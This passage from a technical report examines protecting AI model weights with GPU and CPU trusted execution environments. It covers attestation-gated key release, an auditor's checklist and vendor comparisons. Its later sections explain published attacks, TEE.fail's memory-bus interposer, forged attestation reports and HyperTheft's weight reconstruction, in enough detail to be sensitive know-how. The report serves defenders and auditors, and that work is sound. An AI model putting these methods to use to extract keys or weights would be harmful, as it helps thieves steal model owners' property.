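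There is less independent evidence for the eight-GPU case. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, ran two B300s together in one confidential virtual machine. A second one used two other GPUs in the same server, and each machine could detect only its own pair. They also started confidential virtual machines with four GPUs. A bug in the host's software prevented them from running a workload on all eight before they had to return the hardware.

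Yin and Wang also point out that the tenant cannot verify Fabric Manager, a program on the host that configures the NVLink switches and determines which GPUs can communicate. The tenant can check its GPUs and see whether the connections are working, but cannot verify the routes Fabric Manager has set. NVLink encryption should limit what a misrouted message reveals, but the owner still has to trust a program that the operator controls.

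Blackwell also supports a more direct connection to the CPU. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, let the GPU access the confidential virtual machine's memory over an encrypted link, without staging buffers. The CPU, GPU, firmware, drivers and any PCIe switch in between must all support them. In their May 2026 paper, Yin and Wang still treated this direct connection as a future development.

Rubin, the third generation, extends protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (January 2026) reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of that year. The one-terabyte model does not need a whole rack, but a busy service running on many GPUs would benefit because those GPUs often exchange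 parts of the KV cache. Traffic that leaves the rack still needs its own encryption. The tests by Gu and colleagues and by Yin and Wang covered earlier generations, so they do not show whether NVIDIA's description of Rubin is accurate.

| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Main GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Plaintext behind a firewall |
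| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted | Encrypted | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected; NVIDIA's product page does not say how |

### Google, Amazon and AMD

In early 2026, elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* compared NVIDIA's GPUs with other companies' AI chips. NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only ones with a TEE on the chip itself.

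Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, have secure startup and a built-in hardware identity, but no confidential mode. A Google representative confirmed this at a workshop in October 2025. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, including Blackwell models. An owner who wants this protection on Google's cloud therefore has to use NVIDIA hardware.

Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium, runs in servers built on AWS's Nitro platform, which is designed to prevent AWS staff from accessing customers' machines. Nitro can also attest to the software that is running before the model's owner releases a key. But Nitro's enclaves have historically covered only the CPU, and Trainium has no documented equivalent of NVIDIA's protected GPU memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find it hard to verify restrictions on operators' access, although AWS had a third party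 review Nitro's. The owner therefore relies more on Amazon's design and promises than on a barrier inside the AI chip.

elsiejang1 adds that AWS customers can combine Nitro with the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA, however, requires TDX or SEV on the CPU, so the owner of the one-terabyte model should check that the particular AWS machine provides one of them. Having the right GPU is not enough.

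AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect to a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO, AMD's extension for attached devices. SEV-TIO uses TDISP to set up an authenticated and encrypted link. The GPU itself has no TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat attaching an ordinary accelerator to a CPU's TEE as a fallback, partly because data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted. AMD's encrypted link removes that problem, but the model's owner would still need evidence that the GPU isolates its memory and turns off debugging tools that could read it.

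If a developer runs the same weights on several kinds of chip, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip, since a thief needs just one copy.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly to keep the secrets safe. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the management processor and the operator's administrators. Confidential computing removes most of these. If another tenant took over the host through a flaw like the ones Wiz found in NVIDIA's container software, the owner's private memory would still be encrypted.

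A smaller trusted computing base is easier to trust because a single flaw in any component can expose the weights. If each component has an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with 10 components and about 63% with 100. Real flaws are neither independent nor equally likely, but removing a component still leaves one fewer to inspect and update.

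The remaining trusted computing base is still large. It includes the CPU and GPU, their firmware, NVIDIA's driver, the guest operating system, the serving software and all the libraries these use. Much of NVIDIA's part is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it fully. The confidential virtual machine controls the GPU, so an attacker who gets inside it can use the GPU as the owner does, without breaking the GPU's protection.

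Sometimes the operator's staff remain in the trusted computing base by accident. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers across many machines, can open a command line inside a container and read what is there, even if the container runs in a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator's commands run inside the virtual machine. They propose releasing keys only to an application that has passed its own check, and disabling the guest operating system's tools for dumping memory. This adds a kernel module and a key service that the owner has to trust, but it removes the administrator's easiest route to the weights.

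A TEE can also cover less than a whole virtual machine. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, so the guest operating system doesn't have to be trusted, but developers found it harder to use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another design in which only the AI accelerator can decrypt the weights and the CPU passes on ciphertext, so the CPU's software doesn't need a TEE. In NVIDIA's current design, by contrast, the driver runs inside a TEE on the CPU.

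With today's GPUs, the most practical way to shrink the trusted computing base is to put less software in the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries needed to load and run the model, and auditing those libraries. They also advise keeping secrets out of the program, because anyone who obtains the image can reverse-engineer it. To keep its serving method secret, a company would also have to encrypt that code and decrypt it only inside the TEE.

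### What a TEE does not cover

- Bugs in the code inside the TEE. The serving software is allowed to read the weights, so an attacker who takes control of it can read them too. The vLLM flaw that let outsiders run code through its KV cache connections would be just as dangerous in a confidential virtual machine.
- Side channels, such as the timing and size of data transfers. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. This closes one channel, but the host can still observe others. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from the attacks their system is meant to stop.
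- Advanced physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic ones, such as a device that listens in on the PCIe connection, among the threats that NVIDIA's design should resist. They exclude sophisticated ones, which according to Gu and colleagues include opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. RAND's SL4 calls for a TEE with protection against physical attacks, so an owner aiming for that level also needs guards and locked rooms.
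- Denial of service. The operator can always cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. This does not reveal the weights, since the memory keys are temporary and the hypervisor never has them. But the service stops, and the owner has to check the machine and release the key again before it can resume.

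## Checking the machine before releasing the model's key

Confidential computing protects the model's weights only if the machine has it switched on and runs the right software. The platform operator sets up that machine, and a dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, claim it is confidential and ask for the decryption key. Attestation lets the model's owner check the machine before releasing the key.

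The check relies on measurements, which are cryptographic hashes, short strings calculated from the firmware and software that a machine has loaded. Changing a single bit of the software gives a different hash. A program called the verifier checks the machine's signed measurements, and a key service releases the key to the weights only if that check succeeds.

### The procedure

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes most of the steps below, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the errors that operators should see when a step fails.

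1. The owner builds and signs the software image, which contains the guest operating system, the serving software and a small program that collects evidence. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows little else in it, and no remote login. The signature stops anyone from swapping the image on its way to the machine, because a changed image fails the signature check. It is no help if an attacker controls the build server, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds. A second party compiles the same source code, and any difference between the two results is a warning.
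2. The owner records the expected measurements. As the machine boots, it hashes each component and combines the result with the previous total: new total = hash(old total + hash of the component), where "+" means joining the two strings. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. Recording it in advance stops an operator from substituting an altered kernel, driver or serving program. If the owner forgets to record a new version, the verifier will refuse the legitimate image too.
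3. The owner encrypts the weights, which stops theft from disks and cloud storage. Usually one key encrypts the weights and a second, held by the key service, encrypts the first. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as one message, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. Decryption fails if someone has altered a piece.
4. The operator boots the confidential virtual machine with the approved image and with its GPUs in confidential mode. From here on, the hardware stops the host from reading the machine's memory. If a setting is missing, the launch should fail with an error that names it. An operator who hides the error gains nothing, because the evidence will show the machine's actual state.
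5. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The guest software collects reports from the CPU and GPUs that include this number. An attacker therefore cannot replay a report recorded before someone tampered with the machine. The verifier rejects an old report as stale.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and looks for revoked certificates. Each chip signs with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer, which stops a program from posing as a secure chip. Revocation rules out keys and firmware that the manufacturer no longer trusts. If the revocation data is missing or out of date, the verifier should refuse and name the missing item. These checks cannot detect a forged report signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a real chip.
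7. The verifier compares the reports with the owner's policy. This stops a genuine chip from getting the key while it runs unapproved software or has debugging turned on. The policy also has to exclude the owner's own retired images. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, get the key and exploit the flaw, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". A refusal should name the measurement or rule that caused it.
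8. The key service confirms who is asking, encrypts the key for that particular machine and logs the release. Encrypting it stops anyone on the network from intercepting it. If the service is down or the policy forbids release, the machine gets no key and reports which of the two happened.
9. The guest software decrypts the weights, checks them against a signed list of hashes and loads them. The list stops an attacker from substituting a different model. If the hashes don't match, the service should not start. Only after loading does it accept requests.

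### Linking the reports and the key to one machine

The CPU and GPU come from different manufacturers and sign separate reports. A valid CPU report shows that the approved software is running in a confidential virtual machine, but not that the attached GPU protects its memory. A valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. If the verifier checked the two reports separately, a dishonest operator could pair a valid CPU report with one from a GPU in another building.

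Including the same random number in both reports proves that both are fresh, but not that the chips are in the same machine, since the operator could forward the number to a distant GPU. The approved guest software therefore has to request the GPU's report itself, over the encrypted session it has set up with the GPU it will use. The verifier relies on the CPU's report to know that this software is running, so an attacker who can forge that report can also mislead the verifier about the GPU.

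The policy for the one-terabyte model should require a report from all eight GPUs. If it accepted seven, the remaining GPU could expose 125 gigabytes of weights.

The key service also has to ensure that only the machine that passed the check can read the model's key. Otherwise, an attacker's server could forward the random number to a genuine machine, return that machine's valid report and receive the key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the guest software creates a temporary pair of keys in protected memory and includes the public one in its signed report. The key service uses that public key to encrypt the model's key. An attacker can still relay the messages, but only the genuine machine has the private key needed to decrypt the model's key.

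Containers complicate this further because Kubernetes starts them after the virtual machine launches, and an attestation report usually covers only what the machine contains at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two different containers on one machine therefore have the same attestation, and either could obtain the other's key. Confidential AI, which sells confidential cloud services, had to give each workload its own verifiable identity. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* instead describes running each group of containers in its own small virtual machine.

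### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In June 2026, NVIDIA updated *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture for running a developer's model on a customer's hardware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among several parties, mainly these:

| Party | What it controls | What the others trust it to do | What it should not have |
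|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, software image, key-release policy | Define the approved software | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Data owner | Users, retention of data, what the service may log | Decide which data may enter the service | Unencrypted weights or the model's keys |
| Platform operator | Physical machines, firmware, network, launch | Start the service correctly and keep it available | Unencrypted weights, keys or the contents of protected memory |
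| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation program and measurement tools | Implement the checks correctly and fix flaws | The model's keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, verifier's rules, key service | Enforce the policy and keep records | Administrative control of the host or virtual machine |

The model owner writes the key-release policy, but someone else may run the service that enforces it. In the example from NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix supplies one product that handles attestation and another that stores the keys. Customers can use them as an online service or install them on their own premises.

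In NVIDIA's procedure, the model owner loads its keys and policy into a key service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner controls the key service and only software rules protect it, whoever hosts it is technically able to decrypt the weights. An owner who agrees to an on-site key service should therefore require it to run in its own trusted execution environment, as Confidential AI's does, and prevent the customer's staff from editing the policy.

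The owner of the one-terabyte model, which rents its server, has more choice of key service. The cloud company's service is convenient, but an attacker who took over the owner's cloud administrator account could decrypt the weights after a simple edit to its policy. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. Running the key service on the owner's own machines avoids both dangers, but the owner must build it well and secure its connection to the cloud. A self-run service is the better choice against an OC3 attacker, because that grade includes insiders at the cloud company. At SL4, RAND requires the key to be created and kept inside the trusted execution environment.

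NVIDIA's threat model for the architecture is more cautious than its *Conclusion*, which states that "The model is secure." The threat model excludes the usual gaps in a TEE's protection, such as side channels and physical attacks. It also excludes a malicious image from the model owner, an application that logs customers' text, and a compromised administrator of the verifier or key service.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters most when the machine is on a customer's premises. An owner who thinks the customer might steal the model needs other protection there, such as sealed equipment and inspections.

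NVIDIA's tested example also has too little memory for the one-terabyte model. Its eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs have about 760 gibibytes (816 gigabytes) in total. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies the mode that gives each confidential virtual machine only one of those GPUs, with about 96 gigabytes. The architecture also lists the B200 as supported, but the owner would have to run its own tests on an eight-GPU B200 server.

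### A small trusted loader

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* puts the whole serving program inside the confidential virtual machine, along with anything else that can access unencrypted weights, prompts or the KV cache. In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) described a design that requires trusting much less software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains how the company was developing it.

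A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. It receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them, passes them to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. Most of the serving software runs outside that virtual machine and treats the loader as if it were an AI chip. This software can send the loader work but cannot read the decrypted data.

That separation would not protect the weights if the outside software could send the chip any program, since a program might copy the weights into its output. The loader therefore accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs code that several engineers have reviewed. The loader also goes through attestation before a key service gives it any keys.

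This design lets engineers change the scheduler or the request queue every day without changing the loader's measurements. Changes to the programs that run on the chip need a review and a new signature, but not a new loader. A flaw in the outside software, such as the one in vLLM's cache connections, would give an attacker encrypted data and the ability to send requests, but not the weights. In NVIDIA's design, the same flaw would expose the weights, and each update to the serving software changes the measurements the owner must approve.

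NVIDIA's approach is better when the platform operator is the main threat, because it encrypts the virtual machine's memory against the hypervisor. It also lets owners use existing serving software. Anthropic's version relied on the cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the building, because sharing encrypted host memory with AI chips was not yet well established. Anthropic's version also makes the build server a prime target, since anyone who could get a malicious program signed might extract the weights without tampering with the loader.

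The loader would be more useful to a developer that updates its software often and has some confidence in its cloud company. Memory encryption matters more when the model runs on a customer's premises. A developer could combine the two by running a loader inside a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, but Anthropic described its own work as early research and did not announce a finished product.

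### The Weight Custody Manifest

The model owner and the custodian, who runs the key service, need to agree on exactly which machines may have the key. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for recording that agreement. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE described it for the Agentic AI Foundation. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and required evidence. The model's builder and the custodian both sign it. The key service must be configured in advance with which manifest to accept, because an attacker could write and sign one with a different policy.

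NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* provides for an emergency stop to key releases, but a machine that is already running still has its key. The Weight Custody Manifest requires the machine to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving the model and erase the key if that permission lapses. This depends on a reliable clock and software that actually clears the memory.

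*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python process, using synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration therefore does not show that the system works on secure hardware. When Siddique ran an example, a request with the approved measurement received the key and one with a different measurement did not. The standard's 91 public tests also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

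OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public tests are good evidence that the rules work as written, but an owner can only rely on OPAQUE's claim about the hardware until the owner tests the machine it plans to use.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google's Gemini is a public example of a frontier model running outside its developer's data centres. In April 2026, Google Cloud announced a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models on Blackwell GPUs for Google Distributed Cloud customers whose sites have an outside connection. Google already supported air-gapped sites, which have none.

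Cirrascale, an infrastructure company, also offers Gemini for connected and air-gapped sites. In *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Cirrascale's Driggers says that the full model runs on hardware belonging to Cirrascale or the customer, "completely outside of Google". According to the article, confidential computing protects the model, and the model vanishes when someone unplugs the server. One would expect this if the unencrypted weights exist only in memory.

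NVIDIA emphasises that its technology protects customers' prompts and the data they use to adapt Gemini. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that it protects model owners against unauthorised access and tampering.

These accounts, which come from the companies selling the service and from the press, describe where the weights run and what kind of technology protects them. To judge how well that technology works, an auditor would also need the approved measurements, the key-release policy, the name of the key service's operator, and records of machines that failed the check.

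A machine at an air-gapped site cannot contact Google for a key, so the key service has to be on site or someone has to bring the key in. NVIDIA advises storing the GPU's reference measurements at such sites in advance. If a chipmaker later revokes a certificate, the verifier can't detect this until someone delivers the update.

### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should run these tests on the actual machine, with a harmless key in place of the real one. NVIDIA's acceptance tests cover many of them, and NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* helps with the inventory. The auditor should also try to relay a report, rebuild the image and find out who can change the policy.

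| Check | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Start the approved image and request the test key | The key arrives only after attestation succeeds | Verifier's decision and key-release log |
| Change one file in the image, then one launch setting | No key either time | Refusals naming the changed measurements |
| Turn off confidential mode on one GPU | No key | Error or refusal naming the GPU's mode |
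| Submit an old report, then relay a fresh one from another machine | The verifier rejects the old report; the relaying machine cannot read the key | Verifier's log and a record of the relay test |
| Remove the revocation data or let it expire | No key | Error naming the missing or expired data |
| Start an image that the owner has retired | No key | Refusal and the current list of approved measurements |
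| Disconnect the key service | The model does not start | Error naming the key service |
| Disable the model's key and restart | The model does not start | Refusal with the key's identifier and policy version |
| Try remote login, debugging and a memory dump from the host | Each attempt fails or reveals no weights or keys | Logs of each attempt |
| Rebuild the image from its source code | The measurements match | Both sets of measurements |
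| List everyone who can edit the policy, approve measurements or administer the key service | Nobody from the platform operator; no one can make a change alone | Access lists and approval records |
| Record the CPU, GPUs, firmware and software versions | They match a configuration that the owner has tested | Signed inventory and test results |

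## How hardware protection has been broken

Attestation reports can be trusted only if the keys that sign them stay secret. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract a signing key from a fully updated server. They could then produce valid reports for machines that had no protection in place. The attack exploits the method processors use to encrypt memory, which chipmakers chose because it is fast and can cover large amounts of memory.

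### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel's SGX all use deterministic encryption. The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the operation as:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here v is the value, a is its address and c is the ciphertext. The function T turns the address into a mask m, P encrypts with the secret key, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Writing the same value to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext both times.

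Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one memory address and writes to it four times. An observer who taps the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory chips, sees only ciphertext.

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Randomised encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7F | 7F |
| 2 | Yes | 7F | A2 |
| 3 | No | 3C | 09 |
| 4 | Yes | 7F | D4 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can tell that writes 1, 2 and 4 contain the same value and write 3 contains a different one. If the observer caused write 1 by sending a request whose answer they know is yes, they can read 7F as "yes" from then on. Randomised encryption prevents this matching because the same value encrypts differently each time.

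This method works best on data with few possible values. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which is 16 weights in the running example. Those weights have 256¹⁶ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible combinations, too many to list in a codebook. Cryptographic keys are an easier target because the software that uses them often handles only a few bits at a time.

Early versions of SGX, which ran on PCs, randomised their encryption. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes a scheme of this kind in which each 64-byte block has a 64-bit version number that changes with every write. The ciphertext depends on both the address and that number, and a tag exposes any alteration. An attacker could still put back an old block with its old number and tag, so the scheme adds a freshness check, which is a tree of further checks covering the version numbers. The processor keeps the top of the tree on the chip.

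The version numbers alone take up an eighth as much space as the data. For all 2 tebibytes of ordinary memory in the running example, they would take up 256 gibibytes. The tree also slows the machine down because the processor has to fetch parts of it along with the data. Each added level multiplies the protected memory by eight, according to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021. Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That would have taken about four more levels, so Intel removed the tree instead. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement protects against a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, but not against one who watches it change.

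### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack from October 2025. The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the signals passing through. It works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The interposer could record only one of the server's memory channels, so they changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. A dishonest platform operator could do the same.

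The researchers targeted an Intel program that holds the machine's certification key, which is used to certify the keys that sign TDX and SGX reports. When the program signs something, it splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a short table (16 entries for four-bit pieces, for example). The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry and saw which ones came up again. From a single signing operation, they recovered the secret number and then the certification key. The machines were fully updated and had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate".

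The researchers could use the certification key to sign a report containing any measurements. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. They combined a forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and ran their GPU work outside any trusted execution environment (TEE). They did this with two applications, one of them an interface to a language model. Forging the CPU report was enough to defeat both the CPU and GPU checks, because the verifier's trust in the GPU report depends on the CPU report.

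A thief could therefore steal the one-terabyte model without copying it through a memory probe. The thief could buy a server with a suitable processor, extract its certification key and forge a report that includes the thief's own public key. If the owner's policy accepted any genuine processor, the key service would encrypt the model's key for the thief. The thief would also need the encrypted weights, which are on the platform operator's disks. Guards around the owner's rented server would not prevent this, because the thief would be attacking a different machine.

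AMD's newest processors hide a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a probe on the memory bus can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used such a probe to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor.

Two attacks made public a few weeks earlier worked on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap used much the same method against SGX and took under 45 minutes. Battering RAM interfered with the memory, rather than only monitoring it, by making two addresses lead to the same location. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, attackers could use Battering RAM to read and write SGX memory in plaintext and falsify attestation on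 SEV-SNP.

### Attacks that need only software

An administrator can carry out a software attack without physical access to the machine, and chipmakers promise that their hardware will resist a malicious hypervisor. In the CacheWarp attack, which researchers disclosed in 2023, the hypervisor used a faulty processor instruction on AMD machines to undo some of a guest virtual machine's recent work, so the guest continued from an outdated state. AMD fixed this with an update to the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level software.

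Yuan and colleagues targeted the models themselves with their 2024 attack, HyperTheft. They recorded where ciphertext repeated while a neural network ran on AMD's SEV, and trained another network to turn those records into working weights. They did not need to query the victim model or know its structure, and one run was enough for a yes-or-no task. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy in tests. These weights performed the same task as the originals but were not exact copies.

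HyperTheft is a greater threat to smaller models that run entirely on a CPU than to the one-terabyte model. Its tests covered tasks such as recognising images and diagnosing disease from chest X-rays, which are far simpler than the work of a large language model. The one-terabyte model also does its main calculations in GPU memory, where an observer of the CPU's ciphertext cannot see them. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that memory-access patterns can also reveal the weights of a network running inside SGX.

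*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, on AMD processors that run two threads on each core. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the hypervisor could change an internal setting that should have been out of its reach. This corrupted the guest's stack pointer, which a program uses to find its temporary data and return to the right place in its code. The researchers recovered a private key, bypassed a password login and gained administrator rights inside the guest. Someone with those rights could read the model's weights.

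SecurityWeek reported that AMD rated StackWarp as low severity and had offered patches for its server processors since July 2025. That rating understates the risk for a model owner who distrusts the host's administrator, because the administrator already has all the access the attack requires. The owner should release keys only to machines running the patched version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a problem that firmware updates cannot fix. AMD's processors sign attestation reports with a key that depends on the firmware version. The chip hashes a secret root seed repeatedly and gives newer firmware a value from earlier in the chain. Because a hash cannot be reversed, an attacker who steals the value for old firmware cannot calculate the one for newer firmware, but an attacker who has the root seed can calculate the values for every version.

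Shen and Qin extracted that seed from an AMD Milan processor using only software. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses that store the seed. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version. The attacker has to replace the machine's firmware, which a platform operator can do through the baseboard management controller.

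AMD introduced version-dependent keys so that flaws in old firmware would not undermine new firmware, but on Milan processors they still do. AMD replied that the fuse problem needed no action because an attacker would first have to exploit the earlier flaw. But an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware, so the model's owner should exclude Milan processors from the key-release policy.

Shen and Qin also review attacks on machine startup. In RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026), the hypervisor interferes while an AMD processor is setting up its memory protection. AMD has issued updates for both. In BadAML (2025), the host supplies hardware-description tables containing code, which the guest's kernel then runs. Boot measurements can leave these tables out, so an approved image might run the operator's code and still pass attestation. The Ritual engineer reports that Intel's TDX can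 measure the tables, but that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for them. An auditor should ask whether the owner's approved measurements include the tables.

Some designs save time by keeping only a few of a model's operations in a TEE and sending the rest to an ordinary GPU after disguising the numbers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports that a common version of this design reuses its secret disguises. The researchers recovered one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in about six minutes. Their method also worked against models with 405 billion parameters. An owner whose GPUs have a confidential mode can avoid this risk by keeping the whole model inside TEEs.

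### Whether physical attacks should count

The chipmakers say they never promised to stop physical attacks like these. Intel (2025) cited its 2021 paper in response to WireTap and Battering RAM, and declined to list them as vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode, available on newer Xeon processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode does not stop TEE.fail, which only has to read ciphertext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the attack affects those newer processors too, but maintains the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations. Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the encryption engine, so machines already in use will remain vulnerable.

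Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves should resist attacks that rely on physical access. They are meant to keep control of the data away from whoever runs the chip, and that party can usually touch it. The chipmakers' technical documents did state the limits of the protection, so the attacks don't contradict what was promised there, but a model owner who buys protection against the platform operator still needs it to work against the operator's technicians.

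The chipmakers' position is plausible in a guarded cloud data centre. The Ritual engineer describes Google's armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a server and retrieve the data without anyone noticing. Getting the equipment is hardly an obstacle, since it costs no more than the whole budget RAND assumes for its weakest grade of attacker. The owner therefore depends on the operator's control over who can open a server. To guard against the insiders in RAND's OC3 grade, the owner should ask whether a technician can ever work on a machine alone, and who checks the machine afterwards.

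Guards don't help if a government orders the operator to cooperate. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. With these letters, the government demands records and forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The Ritual engineer suggests that such a letter could also force a chipmaker to hand over a processor's keys, but calls this speculative. Johnson and colleagues do confirm that Intel keeps a copy of a root key from which it derives a processor's certification key.

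The chipmakers' position is much weaker when the model runs on a customer's premises, where nobody would stop the customer from attaching a probe. A model owner who could trust the customer not to do that would have less need for a TEE. Confidential computing still protects the weights there against outside hackers and against employees without physical access to the machine, but it cannot reliably protect them from a customer determined to steal the model.

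Some blockchain networks had a similar problem because they let a stranger's machine join if it had a valid attestation. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that publicly responded to the 2025 attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, one of the systems attacked in TEE.fail, points out that the researchers used a lab copy and that its own security model already accounted for such attacks. BuilderNet admits only approved operators.

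### Defences and their limits

Physical control of the hardware is the main defence for now. For rented servers, this means guards, records of who opens a machine, and a second person present during repairs. On a customer's premises, seals and inspections may reveal tampering only after the weights have been stolen. The model's owner can station its own staff there, but it should not keep its most valuable models at the sites of customers it doesn't trust.

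The owner can also restrict the key to known machines. Ordinary attestation proves what a machine is running but not who has custody of it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it looks after. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation report. A thief who extracts a key from some other server fails the check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to the server's own processor. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Other methods work in similar ways:

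| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP | Not meant for other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Covers only Intel processors |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own certificates | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype; the Arm tests used an emulator |
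| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security module | Confidential virtual machines | The module is another possible target; its reports take 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Independent organisations, partly through site visits | Processors in a shared registry | Visits are costly and hard to scale |

The owner should find out whether its cloud company provides signed evidence that a machine is the company's own. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft's Azure and AWS's Nitro did. Google provided it for its managed container service, Confidential Space, but not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, although it was reportedly working on this.

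All these methods depend on the honesty of whoever certifies the server. If a customer certifies its own server, the model's owner can't tell from the certificate whether the customer has tampered with the server. The model's owner could instead inspect the server and certify it. This would stop a thief from substituting another machine, but the customer could still attach a probe after the inspection.

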